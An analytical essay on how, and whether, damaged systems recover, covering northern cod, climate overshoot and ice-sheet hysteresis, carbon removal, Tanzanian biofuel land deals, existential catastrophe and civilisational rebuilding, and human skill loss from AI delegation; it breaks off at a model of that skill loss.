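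Cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence, on the other side of Newfoundland, have not recovered and have been in the critical zone since 1990. The department's *Stock Status Update of Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua)* (2026) puts their spawning biomass at about 21,700 tonnes, 30% of the limit. The current ban on commercial fishing aimed at these cod dates from 2022, and reported landings in the two most recent seasons were only 139 and 84 tonnes. Even with no catch, the department's model gave a 4% chance of any increase in spawning biomass over four years, and none of its 10,000 simulations reached the limit. The department attributes these odds to high natural mortality, though unmonitored recreational fishing may account for part of it. The department thus expects this stock to keep shrinking under almost no fishing, even though it expects another stock of the same species to stay healthy under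 heavier fishing.

### How other stocks have recovered

Like northern cod, many other fish stocks have recovered slowly. Hutchings (2000), in *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes*, examined 90 stocks and found very little evidence of rapid recovery after prolonged declines, except possibly in herring and their relatives. A follow-up, *Influence of population decline, fishing, and spawner variability*, found that many populations that had declined by more than 60% in 15 years showed little or no recovery in the next 15, despite much less fishing. Hutchings and Reynolds (2004), in *Marine Fish Population Collapses*, examined more than 230 populations, whose breeding numbers had fallen by a median of 83% from their known historic levels. They concluded that reducing fishing is clearly necessary for recovery but often not enough.

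*Resilience and Recovery of Overexploited Marine Populations* (Neubauer et al., 2013) gives a more hopeful outlook, although Hutchings co-wrote it. It covers 153 fish and invertebrate stocks that had fallen below half of B_MSY, some more than once, which gave 184 cases, and estimates how long each took or would take to return to B_MSY. A stock with an average growth rate and fishing history could generally recover within ten years if managers quickly cut fishing below F_MSY, the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and the stock never fell below 20% of B_MSY.

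Part of the difference comes from the target. Hutchings asked whether fish return to their former abundance, whereas Neubauer and colleagues used B_MSY, which is usually far lower. The 2026 limit implies a B_MSY of about 594,000 tonnes for northern cod, so 34 years after the closure the stock is still at only 91% of even this lower target.

Stocks that had fallen below 20% of B_MSY also took longer to recover, and their recovery times were much harder to predict. Atlantic halibut off New England had spent about a century at roughly 1% of B_MSY before rebuilding began, and such stocks can take decades to recover. Surprisingly, a long history of moderate overfishing seemed to speed up later recovery, perhaps because the fish had adapted by maturing earlier. Very intense overfishing over a long period slowed recovery.

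Fishing less made recovery more reliable as well as faster. For stocks at 40% of B_MSY, the median recovery time was five years with no fishing and eight years with fishing at F_MSY. The time by which three quarters would recover was 10 years with no fishing and 27 years at F_MSY. A government that can stop the fishing therefore has at least a 75% chance of recovering such a stock within 15 years, but one that can only hold fishing at F_MSY does not. Of the 62 stocks still depleted at the time of the study, only 23% had fishing rates below F_MSY.

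### Does strong management cause recovery?

In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), Ray Hilborn and colleagues compiled trends for scientifically assessed stocks that make up half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were increasing and had reached proposed target levels. Regions with less-developed management had three times the harvest rate and half the abundance of these stocks. Sustainable Fisheries UW concludes in *Fish populations around the world are improving* that fisheries management works.

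Whether global fish stocks have recovered on average depends on how the average and the target are defined. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, combined five ways of averaging the stocks with two targets, B_MSY as the assessments estimate it and half of the largest biomass on record. In four of the ten combinations, stocks had not yet recovered on average. Up to 48% of individual stocks were below their biomass target in 2016, and up to 46% were declining. Results were consistently worse when the target was half of the largest biomass on record, because that target tends to be higher.

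Comparing regions also cannot show on its own that management caused the difference. Countries with strong management tend to be richer, and may have fish that grow faster or waters that have changed less. A stock's recovery can also cause a lower harvest rate instead of resulting from one. If the quota stays at 20,000 tonnes while a run of good feeding years doubles the stock from 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes, the harvest rate falls from 20% to 10% without any action by managers. The stock then appears to have recovered because of lighter fishing.

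Neubauer and colleagues offer a better test because their model accounts for each stock's growth rate, depletion and fishing history. Fishing pressure still made a substantial difference. They also report that eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna were heading for collapse until managers cut the catch, after which the trend reversed. Neither piece of evidence is as good as an experiment, since the model cannot adjust for every change in the ocean. But together with the fact that uncaught fish can go on to breed, they make it hard to believe that management has no effect.

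Canadian cod cast doubt on the claim that strong management explains nearly everything. Northern cod are among the most closely studied fish in the world, and fishing has killed few of them for two decades, yet their biomass did not grow between 2016 and 2024. Where they live may be part of the reason. *Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts* (2026) estimated how many breeding daughters a female would produce over her lifetime if nobody fished. The estimates for cod tended to be higher in the eastern Atlantic than in the western, so a European government may achieve more than Canada with the same cut in fishing.

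Canada also shows that strong management can exist where recovery is difficult. Governments often tighten their rules after a collapse, so some of the strictest management applies to the stocks in the worst condition. Comparisons that ignore this could understate what management achieves, just as comparisons that ignore wealth and fast-growing fish could overstate it. Hilborn and colleagues, quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Global fisheries management is working, study asserts* (2020), say that researchers still need to understand why some stocks improve much faster than others after fishing falls. One possible reason, based on the cod, is that stopping fishing works best when fishing is what kills most of the fish. In the northern Gulf, fishing no longer kills most of the cod, and even a government with full power over the fleet has only a 4% chance of seeing any growth in four years.

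## The time allowed for recovery: climate change

Four years is a short time for a cod stock to grow, and the same stock might look less hopeless over forty years. The time allowed matters even more for the climate, because some parts of it respond to human action within decades and others take thousands of years.

The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines irreversibility relative to a chosen time scale. In the glossary in its *Annex I* (2023), a disturbed state is irreversible if recovery "due to natural processes" would take much longer than that time scale. The loss of a glacier that would take 300 years to grow back is irreversible for a 30-year water plan but not for a study of the next 3,000 years. The definition depends on people only because someone has to choose the time scale.

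The definition leaves out deliberate repair. Global warming counts as irreversible over a century, because the temperature is likely to stay roughly level for a long time after people stop emitting carbon dioxide. The ocean and land slowly absorb some of the gas, and the cooling effect roughly offsets the warming still to come from past emissions. But if people could remove carbon dioxide from the air fast enough, they might lower the temperature within decades.

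Climate scientists have good reasons to leave repair out of their definition of "irreversible". They can use physics to estimate how fast the ocean gives up heat, but not to work out which machines people will own in 2150 or whether voters will pay to run them. Every government also gets the same answer from a definition based on natural recovery, and planners may be less likely to rely on repairs that nobody has arranged. But readers can easily take "irreversible" to mean that nobody could undo a change, when the scientists meant only that natural processes will not reverse it in time.

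### What lower carbon dioxide would restore

The surface temperature would respond soonest. Warming depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total, so they can cool the planet by removing more than they emit. Five years of emissions at current levels adds about 0.1 °C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. People will emit about 43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year, according to the projection in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Each 0.1 °C therefore corresponds to roughly 220 billion tonnes, and removing that much might cool the planet by a similar amount. This is a rule of thumb, since other gases also contribute to warming and the climate may not respond to removal as it does to emissions.

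*Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions* (2022) reports that, in model experiments with carbon removal, many aspects of climate change largely reverse as temperatures fall, if warming has not crossed certain thresholds.

The global average temperature can return to its earlier level before every region's does. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) uses two climate models to compare worlds that warm too far and then cool with worlds that settle at a steady temperature. In one model, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled and later warmed again, because the ocean current that carries heat north was slow to recover. The effect was weaker in the other model, so its size is uncertain. Still, a farmer in northern Europe could face an unfamiliar climate for decades after the global average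 returned to its earlier level.

The deep ocean cools more slowly than the air and will take centuries to release the heat it has absorbed. Warm water takes up more room than cold water, and ice sheets keep melting for a long time, so the sea goes on rising after the air has begun to cool. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that the sea will rise about 80 centimetres by 2300 even if warming never exceeds 1.5 °C, and about 40 centimetres more for every century spent above that level. In the bad outcomes, the rise is about three times as large. *Committed sea-level rise under the Paris Agreement* (2018) found the same rate of about 4 centimetres per decade, but Schleussner and colleagues took their sea-level scenarios from it, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

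If the temperature fell by 0.03 to 0.04 °C per decade after its peak instead of holding steady, the sea in 2300 would be about 40 centimetres lower. People probably cannot restore today's shoreline by then, but those who would accept a smaller rise can do a great deal to achieve it.

Living things may fare worse. *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways* (Meyer, Bentley and colleagues, 2022) modelled more than 30,000 species in a world that temporarily exceeds 2 °C. In the model, dangerous temperatures reached species suddenly and receded gradually. Species that die out during the hot decades do not return when temperatures fall.

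### Ice sheets that need a colder world

The Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by 58 metres. In *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (2020), Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues warmed a computer model of the ice sheet until almost no ice was left. They warmed it by one degree every 10,000 years, slowly enough for the ice to adjust almost fully as the temperature rose. Then they started from bare rock and cooled the model at the same rate. At each full degree they also held the temperature steady until the ice stopped changing.

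In the model, part of the West Antarctic ice sheet eventually collapsed at around 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. Between 6 and 9 °C, Antarctica lost more than 70% of its ice. When temperatures fell again, the West Antarctic ice did not return to its present extent until the planet was at least 1 °C colder than before industrialisation. At pre-industrial temperatures, the Antarctic ice sheet regained nearly all its volume, but much of the ice was in different places.

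Two feedbacks explain most of this hysteresis. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock below sea level, and in places the rock slopes downwards inland. As the edge of the ice retreats down such a slope, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster. The second feedback is that ice melts more easily as its surface sinks into warmer air. In the model, air warms by 8.2 °C for each kilometre of descent, so a drop of 500 metres adds about 4 °C. A tall ice sheet can therefore survive in a climate too warm for snow to build up on bare ground.

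Garbe and colleagues call the loss irreversible because returning to present temperatures would not restore the ice. Lakes that do not clear when people only cut phosphorus are classified in a similar way, and in both cases an agent with a stronger method might succeed. For the ice, that method is to keep the world colder than it was in 1850 for thousands of years. If people used only carbon removal, they would probably have to remove more carbon dioxide than they have ever added. They would also have to want a colder climate, and some people, such as farmers in Canada or Russia, might not want one.

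Garbe and colleagues warn that their results are not projections, because real temperatures change far faster than in their simulations, and that the exact West Antarctic threshold is highly sensitive to the model's settings. The cooling runs also began with no ice at all, so they do not show how much cooling would be needed if only part of West Antarctica had gone, the case people are more likely to face.

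A threshold measured this slowly also does not show how long people have once they cross it. Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023) studied that question in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, using two models of Greenland's ice, which could raise the sea by about 7 metres if it all melted. They warmed each model until 2100, cooled it over periods from 100 to 10,000 years, and tracked the ice for 100,000 years. The hottest runs reached more than 6 °C above pre-industrial levels.

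The ice sheet collapsed when warming stayed above about 1.7 °C in one model and 2.3 °C in the other. But it survived in both when warming fell to 1.5 °C or less by 2200, however high the peak in 2100 had been. The ice responds so slowly that a century or two of heat does not make its collapse inevitable.

Much more ice melted when the cooling was slower. In runs that ended at 0.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, Greenland's melting ice raised sea level by at most about half a metre if the cooling took less than 500 years, and by less than 2 metres if it took 1,000. When the cooling took 5,000 years or more, all the ice could melt before it grew back. In one of the models, a fully melted ice sheet did not regrow at temperatures up to half a degree below the threshold.

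An agent that can cool the planet within a few centuries can therefore save most of Greenland's ice, while one that needs 5,000 years may lose all of it first. In both cases the ice sheet might be full again after 100,000 years, but that would not help people whose cities had been under several metres of water for millennia. The two models agree surprisingly well on these time scales, but both may overestimate the time available if the Arctic warms faster than the study assumed. The study also treats the cooling as given and does not address who would bring it about.

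### The carbon that somebody would have to remove

Climate researchers use *overshoot* to mean a period in which warming exceeds a chosen level and then falls back to it by a certain date, such as 2100. Calling the coming decades an overshoot of 1.5 °C therefore assumes that somebody will bring the temperature back down.

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that a larger exceedance of 1.5 °C was now unavoidable, so the world can meet that limit only by bringing temperatures back down (reproduced in Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). In the best scenario UNEP considers feasible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. Countries would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Their new pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15% if carried out in full.

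The gap between countries' pledges and the 1.5 °C benchmark is smaller than in last year's report, but Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to it, warns that this is not a sign of progress. As with the northern cod, the gap shrank largely because the target changed. The new benchmark lets warming peak higher than the previous one, which had a peak of about 1.6 °C. Current policies would lead to warming of up to 2.8 °C by 2100, and countries' pledges, on the most optimistic reading, to 2.1 °C.

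Schleussner and colleagues estimated how much carbon dioxide people might have to remove. They took a scenario in which emissions reach net zero in 2060 and warming most likely peaks near 1.5 °C, and ran it through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each consistent with what scientists know about the climate's sensitivity. For every version that was too warm in 2060, they calculated the removal R needed to return to 1.5 °C by 2100. In simplified form,

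R = (T − 1.5)/c,

where T is the warming in 2060 and c is the cooling per tonne removed. If T is 1.7 °C and each 100 billion tonnes removed cools the planet by 0.05 °C, for example, R is 400 billion tonnes, or 10 billion a year for 40 years.

In the middle half of the runs, the removal needed was between zero and 400 billion tonnes. The researchers conclude that the world needs the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes in case the climate warms more than expected. They admit that simple models are a poor guide to how the climate responds to removal. The estimate may also now be too low, because it assumes an emissions path that UNEP considers no longer achievable. By the rule of thumb above, cooling from 1.8 to 1.5 °C would require removing roughly 650 billion tonnes, although cutting methane and other gases could provide some of the cooling.

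The Global Carbon Project reports that new methods of removing carbon dioxide, such as machines that filter it from the air, offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions. Fossil emissions are 38.2 billion tonnes a year, so these methods remove less than 2.2 million tonnes a year. At that rate, removing 400 billion tonnes would take more than 180,000 years.

New forests remove far more carbon dioxide, about 1.9 billion tonnes a year, but permanent deforestation releases twice as much. Forests also need land that people may want for food, and climate change threatens the forests, as *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024) points out.

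To remove 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2060, the new methods would have to grow by about 28% a year for 34 years. Young industries sometimes grow that fast, and UNEP notes that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts. But solar panels produce electricity that people want to buy, whereas most of the benefit of removing a tonne of carbon dioxide goes to people other than the buyer. The growth of carbon removal therefore depends much more on governments.

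Reflecting some sunlight back into space might lower the temperature sooner. Schleussner and colleagues warn that using this method to lower the peak of a temperature overshoot could commit people to several centuries of reflecting sunlight and removing carbon. An agent who could start such a scheme might therefore depend on many generations of successors to finish it.

### One rise in the sea, three groups of people

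Suppose warming passes 1.5 °C in 2030 and returns to it in 2100. On Schleussner and colleagues' central figures, the sea would be about 1.1 metres higher in 2300, and 28 centimetres of that would come from the 70 years of overshoot.

A rich coastal city could probably raise its sea walls by a metre in that time. Its engineers cannot lower the ocean, but they do not need to if the target is dry streets and a working port. The city would pay a great deal and might lose its beaches.

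The same metre of sea-level rise could make an atoll state uninhabitable. Much of its land may be no more than two metres above the sea, and the ground is often porous, so seawater can rise behind a sea wall and spoil the fresh water. People can build up low islands with sand and rock, but a small state may not be able to afford it. The IPCC's *Glossary* defines a limit to adaptation as the point at which an *actor* cannot protect its objectives from intolerable risks. The limit is soft if suitable measures may exist but are not currently available, and hard if no measure would work. Limits to adaptation therefore depend on the actor, but the IPCC does not define irreversibility in this way.

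An atoll state that lacks only the money to adapt has reached a soft limit, which a rich ally could remove. If the islanders want to keep their families' own reefs and villages, the limit may be hard, meaning that no amount of money from anyone would remove it. New land in another country might be a fair substitute for someone who mainly wants a safe home, but for others it would only compensate for the loss.

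The prospect of later cooling would not help either government much in its planning. Schleussner and colleagues calculate that it would change what to build now only if a planner looked at least 50 years ahead, even for effects that reverse almost completely. The European Union's adaptation strategy covers about three decades, so a mayor who has to approve a sea wall this year must plan for peak warming.

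People living in 2500 would see the rise differently again. If earlier generations had cooled the planet in time, Greenland would still have most of its ice. If not, the sea might still be rising at a rate that people in 2500 could do little to change. They may also disagree with us about what sea level to aim for. A family whose ancestors left a drowned city ten generations earlier may not want to go back, and a town with a harbour on the new shoreline would suffer if the sea fell.

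### Leaving the repair to later generations

Some people see advantages in letting the temperature rise and leaving later generations to bring it down. Cutting emissions quickly is expensive, and later generations will probably be richer. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people in 2100 will be more than four times as rich as people today, so they could pay the same bill more easily. They may also have much better machines for lowering the temperature. The money saved now could go to hospitals, schools or research, which would help make later generations richer still.

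Economists often express part of this argument through a *discount rate*, which reduces the weight of future costs. At 3% a year, a cost of $1 trillion in 2100 counts as about $110 billion today. At 1% it counts as about $480 billion. The choice of rate can therefore determine the conclusion regardless of the climate evidence, and Schleussner and colleagues point out that it is partly a choice about fairness between generations.

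The argument works only if later generations have the technology, can use it before the damage is beyond repair, and agree to pay for it.

People in 2100 may well be able to remove far more carbon dioxide than we can, but only if somebody builds the early, expensive plants and finds out which methods fail. Schleussner and colleagues note that a generation that makes no plans for removal may leave its successors without the means to do it. Anyone who relies on future removal therefore has a reason to spend much more on it now. Limits on land and safe storage could also hold back even a very inventive society.

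Delay also makes the task bigger. By the same rule of thumb, cooling from 2.8 to 1.5 °C over the century after 2100 would mean removing about 28 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, nearly three quarters of today's fossil emissions. That is more than four times the total for cooling from 1.8 °C. The extra work would roughly cancel the advantage of being four times as rich, so the case for waiting depends mainly on removal becoming much cheaper.

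Whether people in 2100 could act in time depends on what they want to save. Bochow and colleagues' simulations support the argument, since Greenland's ice survived a very hot century when the temperature fell quickly afterwards. The evidence on West Antarctica is less encouraging, because Garbe and colleagues cite observations suggesting that a collapse may already be under way in one part of it, and in their model the ice returns only if the world becomes colder than it was before industrialization. People in 2100, even if they are richer, would be too late to save species that die out this century.

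Willingness to pay seems the weakest part. Removal helps every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay. People may also disagree about how far to cool. People in 2080 could use the same argument to leave removal to their grandchildren, who may be richer still. Today's governments have affordable ways to cut emissions and are using them too slowly. Rogelj attributes the worse outlook in this year's UNEP report mainly to policy reversals in the United States.

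Governments might still agree to pay for carbon removal. People who have lived through the damage may care more about it than we do, and one rich country or a small group of them could remove carbon without waiting for the rest of the world. If the price fell to $100 a tonne, removing 10 billion tonnes a year would cost $1 trillion, a little under 1% of current world output. Governments have spent comparable amounts on defence.

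On balance, the prospect of more capable descendants is a good reason to develop carbon removal, but not to cut emissions more slowly. If we cut emissions quickly and our descendants are as capable as optimists hope, they can use their spare capacity to cool the planet further. If we rely on them to remove the carbon and they cannot or will not do it, they will have to live with a hotter planet and a higher sea.

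Even a complete return to 1.5 °C would not undo the harm done during the overshoot. Cooling in the 2150s would not help people who died in heatwaves in the 2050s. The poorest countries are likely to suffer most. Schleussner and colleagues warn that overshoot could do lasting damage to economic growth in the least developed countries, whose people might then have much less to spend on repair in 2100 than advocates of waiting assume.

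## Damage that weakens the one who must repair it

Damage sometimes takes away the money, health, tools or knowledge that people would have used to repair it. A country that warming has made poorer, for example, has less money to repair what warming has done to it. People who restore lakes and fisheries mostly escape this problem, because a lake turning green doesn't shrink the sewage board's budget, and a fisheries department can set quotas however few fish are left.

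Pols and Romijn point out that a harm can be harder to reverse, without being any larger, when it weakens those who must repair it. A community that suffers a lasting financial loss may no longer be able to afford a repair it could have paid for before. The definition of recoverability relative to an agent covers such cases because it includes the agent's condition in the damaged state.

### One storm and two towns

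Suppose a coastal town has an amount D of unrepaired damage, in arbitrary units. Ordinary wear and bad weather add 4 units a year. With nothing broken, the town could repair 10 units a year, but each unit of outstanding damage costs it half a unit of capacity, because blocked roads delay the builders and people without homes struggle to work. Its repair capacity is therefore 10 − 0.5D, and while any damage remains,

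dD/dt = 4 − (10 − 0.5D) = 0.5D − 6.

The right-hand side is zero at D = 12. Below 12, the town repairs damage faster than it arrives, and D falls to zero. Above 12, damage arrives faster than the town can repair it. The growing damage reduces the town's capacity for repair, so D rises faster.

A richer town nearby has a capacity of 16 − 0.5D and the same wear, so its limit is (16 − 4)/0.5 = 24. It starts with 60% more capacity but can survive twice as much damage, because routine repairs take up 4 units in both towns, leaving 6 to spare in the poorer town and 12 in the richer one.

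Now a storm does 15 units of damage to each town. The poorer town's capacity drops to 2.5, less than it needs for routine repairs. After about two years, its damage reaches 20 units and it can no longer repair anything. The richer town still has a capacity of 8.5 and repairs all its damage in the same time.

Smaller storms can do the same if they come close together. The poorer town can recover from a single storm of 7 units. If a second storm of the same size follows a year later, the damage peaks at about 10.8 and the town still recovers. If the second storm comes after only six months, the damage reaches about 12.6 and the town cannot recover.

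Outside help can rescue the town, but its timing matters. If a neighbour contributes 2 units of repair a year straight after the 15-unit storm, the damage falls below 12 in just under three years and the neighbour can leave. If the neighbour waits a year, the damage grows to about 17, and 2 units a year are no longer enough to reduce it.

A community's capacity for repair does not fall in proportion to the damage, and a disaster can even raise it for a while by bringing in volunteers and emergency money. The video channel A Happier World describes the recovery of Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people and destroyed or damaged 90% of the buildings. Within days a bank had reopened, a few trains were running and the water pumps worked. The city regained its earlier population within a decade. Presumably much of the labour and money came from parts of Japan that the bomb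 had not damaged.

### The swamp at Kisarawe

Pols and Romijn's main example comes from Tanzania, where foreign companies leased land for 99 years to grow jatropha, a shrub whose oily seeds can be made into fuel. In Kisarawe district, near Dar es Salaam, the British company Sun Biofuels took nearly 2,000 hectares. Most households there farmed poor soil, and the city's demand for charcoal had already stripped much of the forest.

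The company destroyed a swamp that had supplied water in the dry months. Villagers whose water used to be 15 to 30 minutes away now had to walk up to 10 kilometres for it, and their farms produced less. They could not afford the heavy machinery to dig the swamp out again. Plantation jobs paid too little to replace the food people had grown for themselves and left them no time to grow it.

Sun Biofuels went bankrupt five years after starting, but the harm did not fade once the company was gone. The land passed to another foreign investor, who planned a livestock ranch with few jobs for local people.

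Further south, in Kilwa, villagers gave up about 34,500 hectares to the Dutch company Bioshape for a single payment of $12 a hectare. The district government took 60% of that, which left $4.80 a hectare. The villagers did not know that the land would pass to the central government when the lease ended. Bioshape went bankrupt too. A Tanzanian land-rights organisation tried for several years to get the land back through the High Court, but failed. Bioshape's wealthy investors had their debts forgiven and moved on to other businesses.

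The case only partly fits the model of the two towns. The villagers never had bulldozers or the legal power to cancel a lease, so they couldn't have repaired some of the harm even at the start. The projects took away land, water, and the time and food that depended on them. The World Bank estimates that rural Tanzanians get between a quarter and a half of their "income" from such shared resources, so the loss probably left the villagers with much less to spend on any repair.

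The two weaknesses need different remedies. Pols and Romijn suggest making companies pay a deposit in case they fail, and this money could be used to hire the bulldozers. They also suggest letting villagers keep their land rights and become co-owners of the plantation, which would preserve the capacity the villagers already have.

### When nobody is left outside the damage

The villagers could at least turn to courts, charities and a government that the projects had not harmed. A catastrophe that damaged the whole world would leave nobody outside it to help.

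Some definitions of the worst catastrophes depend on whether humanity can recover. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. On either definition, a war that killed 99% of people would not count if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt, although it would be by far the worst event in history.

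The recovering agent here is humanity, including everyone not yet born, and it has as long as humanity lasts to recover. This standard is so lenient that a recovery taking 3,000 years would meet it without helping anyone who lived through the collapse.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that if the definition of existential catastrophe depends on how things actually turn out, people living just after an event could not be sure whether it was one. A world dictatorship, for example, might look permanent and then fall. Greaves therefore also considers a definition based on *expected value*, the average value of possible futures, weighted by their likelihood. Under this definition, a collapse that left humanity with very poor prospects would be an existential catastrophe even if people later got lucky and recovered.

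The definitions also differ over survivors who could rebuild but never do. One of Greaves's examples is a war or pandemic after which advanced technology "never re-emerges", which covers both people who cannot rebuild it and people who do not want to. "Potential" seems at first to cover only inability. But Greaves tentatively suggests that losing potential is best understood as losing expected value. If so, a low chance that people *will* rebuild matters as much as a low chance that they can.

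### Could the survivors rebuild?

Human extinction would take an extraordinarily deadly disaster, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the question. Between 100 and 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the Earth. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, with the same odds for each group, that chance rises to 45%.

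These calculations assume that one group's fate does not affect another's, but a change in climate might starve many groups at once. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

It also matters who survives. In the nineteenth century, more than 100 trained and well-supplied men of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic, where Inuit hunters had lived for thousands of years. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who mostly know how to grow food without modern industry. After a collapse, a farmer from Kisarawe might be better able to recover than an engineer from London.

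Rebuilding industry would be harder than staying alive. In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez guessed that people who had farming but nothing else from the modern world would take about 10,000 years to industrialise, then estimated how much each thing that survived a collapse would shorten or lengthen that time.

| What survivors would have | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Leftover equipment, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
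| Knowledge, mainly in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| A population that grows quickly | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | about 3 to 90 times |

The resulting recovery time is 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years if Britain's industrial revolution was a lucky accident.

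Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls the estimate of their effect very speculative. Without that effect, the first range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years, and at the slow end the survivors would take longer than people starting from nothing. Rodriguez published the draft with a warning that parts of it are probably wrong, and has since come to think that permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely.

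The estimate for knowledge is based on libraries. About 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books there could last for centuries. But having an example to study isn't always enough. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete and didn't recover it until 1824, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing. People on one of the Torres Islands in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up less skilled than their teacher and a small group may have no exceptional pupil to make up for it.

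A small population could therefore get stuck in the same way as the poorer town. Few people produce few new ideas, so farming stays unproductive and cannot feed more people. People who are close to going hungry are also unwilling to risk a harvest on an experiment. Rodriguez doubts that such a trap would hold, because survivors could copy old methods instead of inventing new ones, but lists it among the ways the draft could be wrong.

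The possibility of a trap also weakens the draft's estimate that humanity would have at least a 97% chance of recovering its technology. Rodriguez gets this figure by comparing the estimated recovery time with the rate at which natural disasters might wipe people out, assumed to be 1 in 870,000 a year. The calculation shows that humanity would probably have enough time. But more time helps only if people are making progress, and the poorer town gets worse every year once it has passed its limit.

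### Coal, climate and the next society

Survivors might also lack fuel, as the philosopher William MacAskill discusses in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which A Happier World summarises. If 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would be about as many as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to take apart and copy. They would probably need coal before they could make renewable energy equipment, and people are rapidly using up the coal that is easy to reach. MacAskill also cites Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation and thinks that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult.

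Rodriguez is less worried, because one surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850, and charcoal could replace some coal. This is good evidence that survivors would have enough fuel after a collapse in the near future, but much weaker evidence if the collapse came in 2200 or the survivors were on another continent. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough resources to recover once or a few times, but is less confident about many recoveries, since each would use up some of what the next one needed.

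In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), MacAskill argues that even severe warming would be unlikely to lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Heat would be disastrous for hot, poor countries with little capacity to adapt, but richer countries could adapt, and temperate regions would suffer much less. Even if he is right about civilisation as a whole, some countries may never recover.

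Rodriguez has become more pessimistic mainly because of the climate. If warming were extreme enough, survivors might find farming much harder than the first farmers did, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. This concern is compatible with MacAskill's argument, which is about whether warming would cause a collapse, not whether people could recover from one in a hotter world.

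Population growth is uncertain too. A reader of Rodriguez's draft objected that people already have too few children to replace themselves, and that birth rates might not rise again after a collapse.

Past disasters give some reason to expect recovery. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, yet the population returned to its earlier level within about two centuries, and the economy kept developing. The city of Rome recovered much more slowly and did not pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s. But no disaster on record has killed more than about 20% of the world's people, so there were always undamaged regions to trade with and learn from. The estimates of industrial recovery also all rest on a single industrial revolution. The evidence that survivors could feed themselves seems fairly strong, but the claim that they would industrialise within a few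 thousand years is closer to an educated guess.

Haydn Belfield, who has written a chapter on the subject, thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, Belfield argues that it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. A society that regained electricity and railways under a brutal dictatorship would have recovered by an engineer's standard, but not by that of someone who also wanted to restore democracy.

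### Skills that people hand over to AI

People can also lose the ability to recover while everything still seems to work. If an AI system does a job well for years, the people who used to do it may forget how, and they may not find out until the system fails.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors as they got used to an AI tool that helps find adenomas, a kind of growth that could become cancer, during colonoscopies. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that after 12 weeks, the doctors' detection rate without the tool had dropped by 21% in relative terms. A doctor who used to find adenomas in 28 out of 100 patients would now find them in about 22. This before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the tool caused the drop, because the patients or the workload might also have changed.

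Park and colleagues combine this result with three others in a mathematical model of skill loss. To do so, they treat four quite different measurements as the same thing.

| Activity | What researchers measured | What the model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Detection without AI fell by 21% after 12 weeks | Doctors lost 21% of their skill |
| Studying | Students with unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on an exam without it | Students lost 17% of their skill in four sessions |
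| Navigation | People who used GPS more had a greater decline in spatial memory over three years (a correlation of −0.68) | Users lost about 30% of their skill |
| Flying | 38% of airline pilots failed basic awareness tasks | Pilots lost 38% of their skill over about 20 years |

Some of these conversions are doubtful. The students may never have learned the material, rather than forgotten it. When other students used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints but no direct answers, the deficit disappeared. A correlation measures how closely GPS use and memory loss go together, but not how much memory people lost. None of the four figures shows whether the skills came back when people practised again, which matters most for recovery.

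### A threshold that exists in a model

In the model, H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

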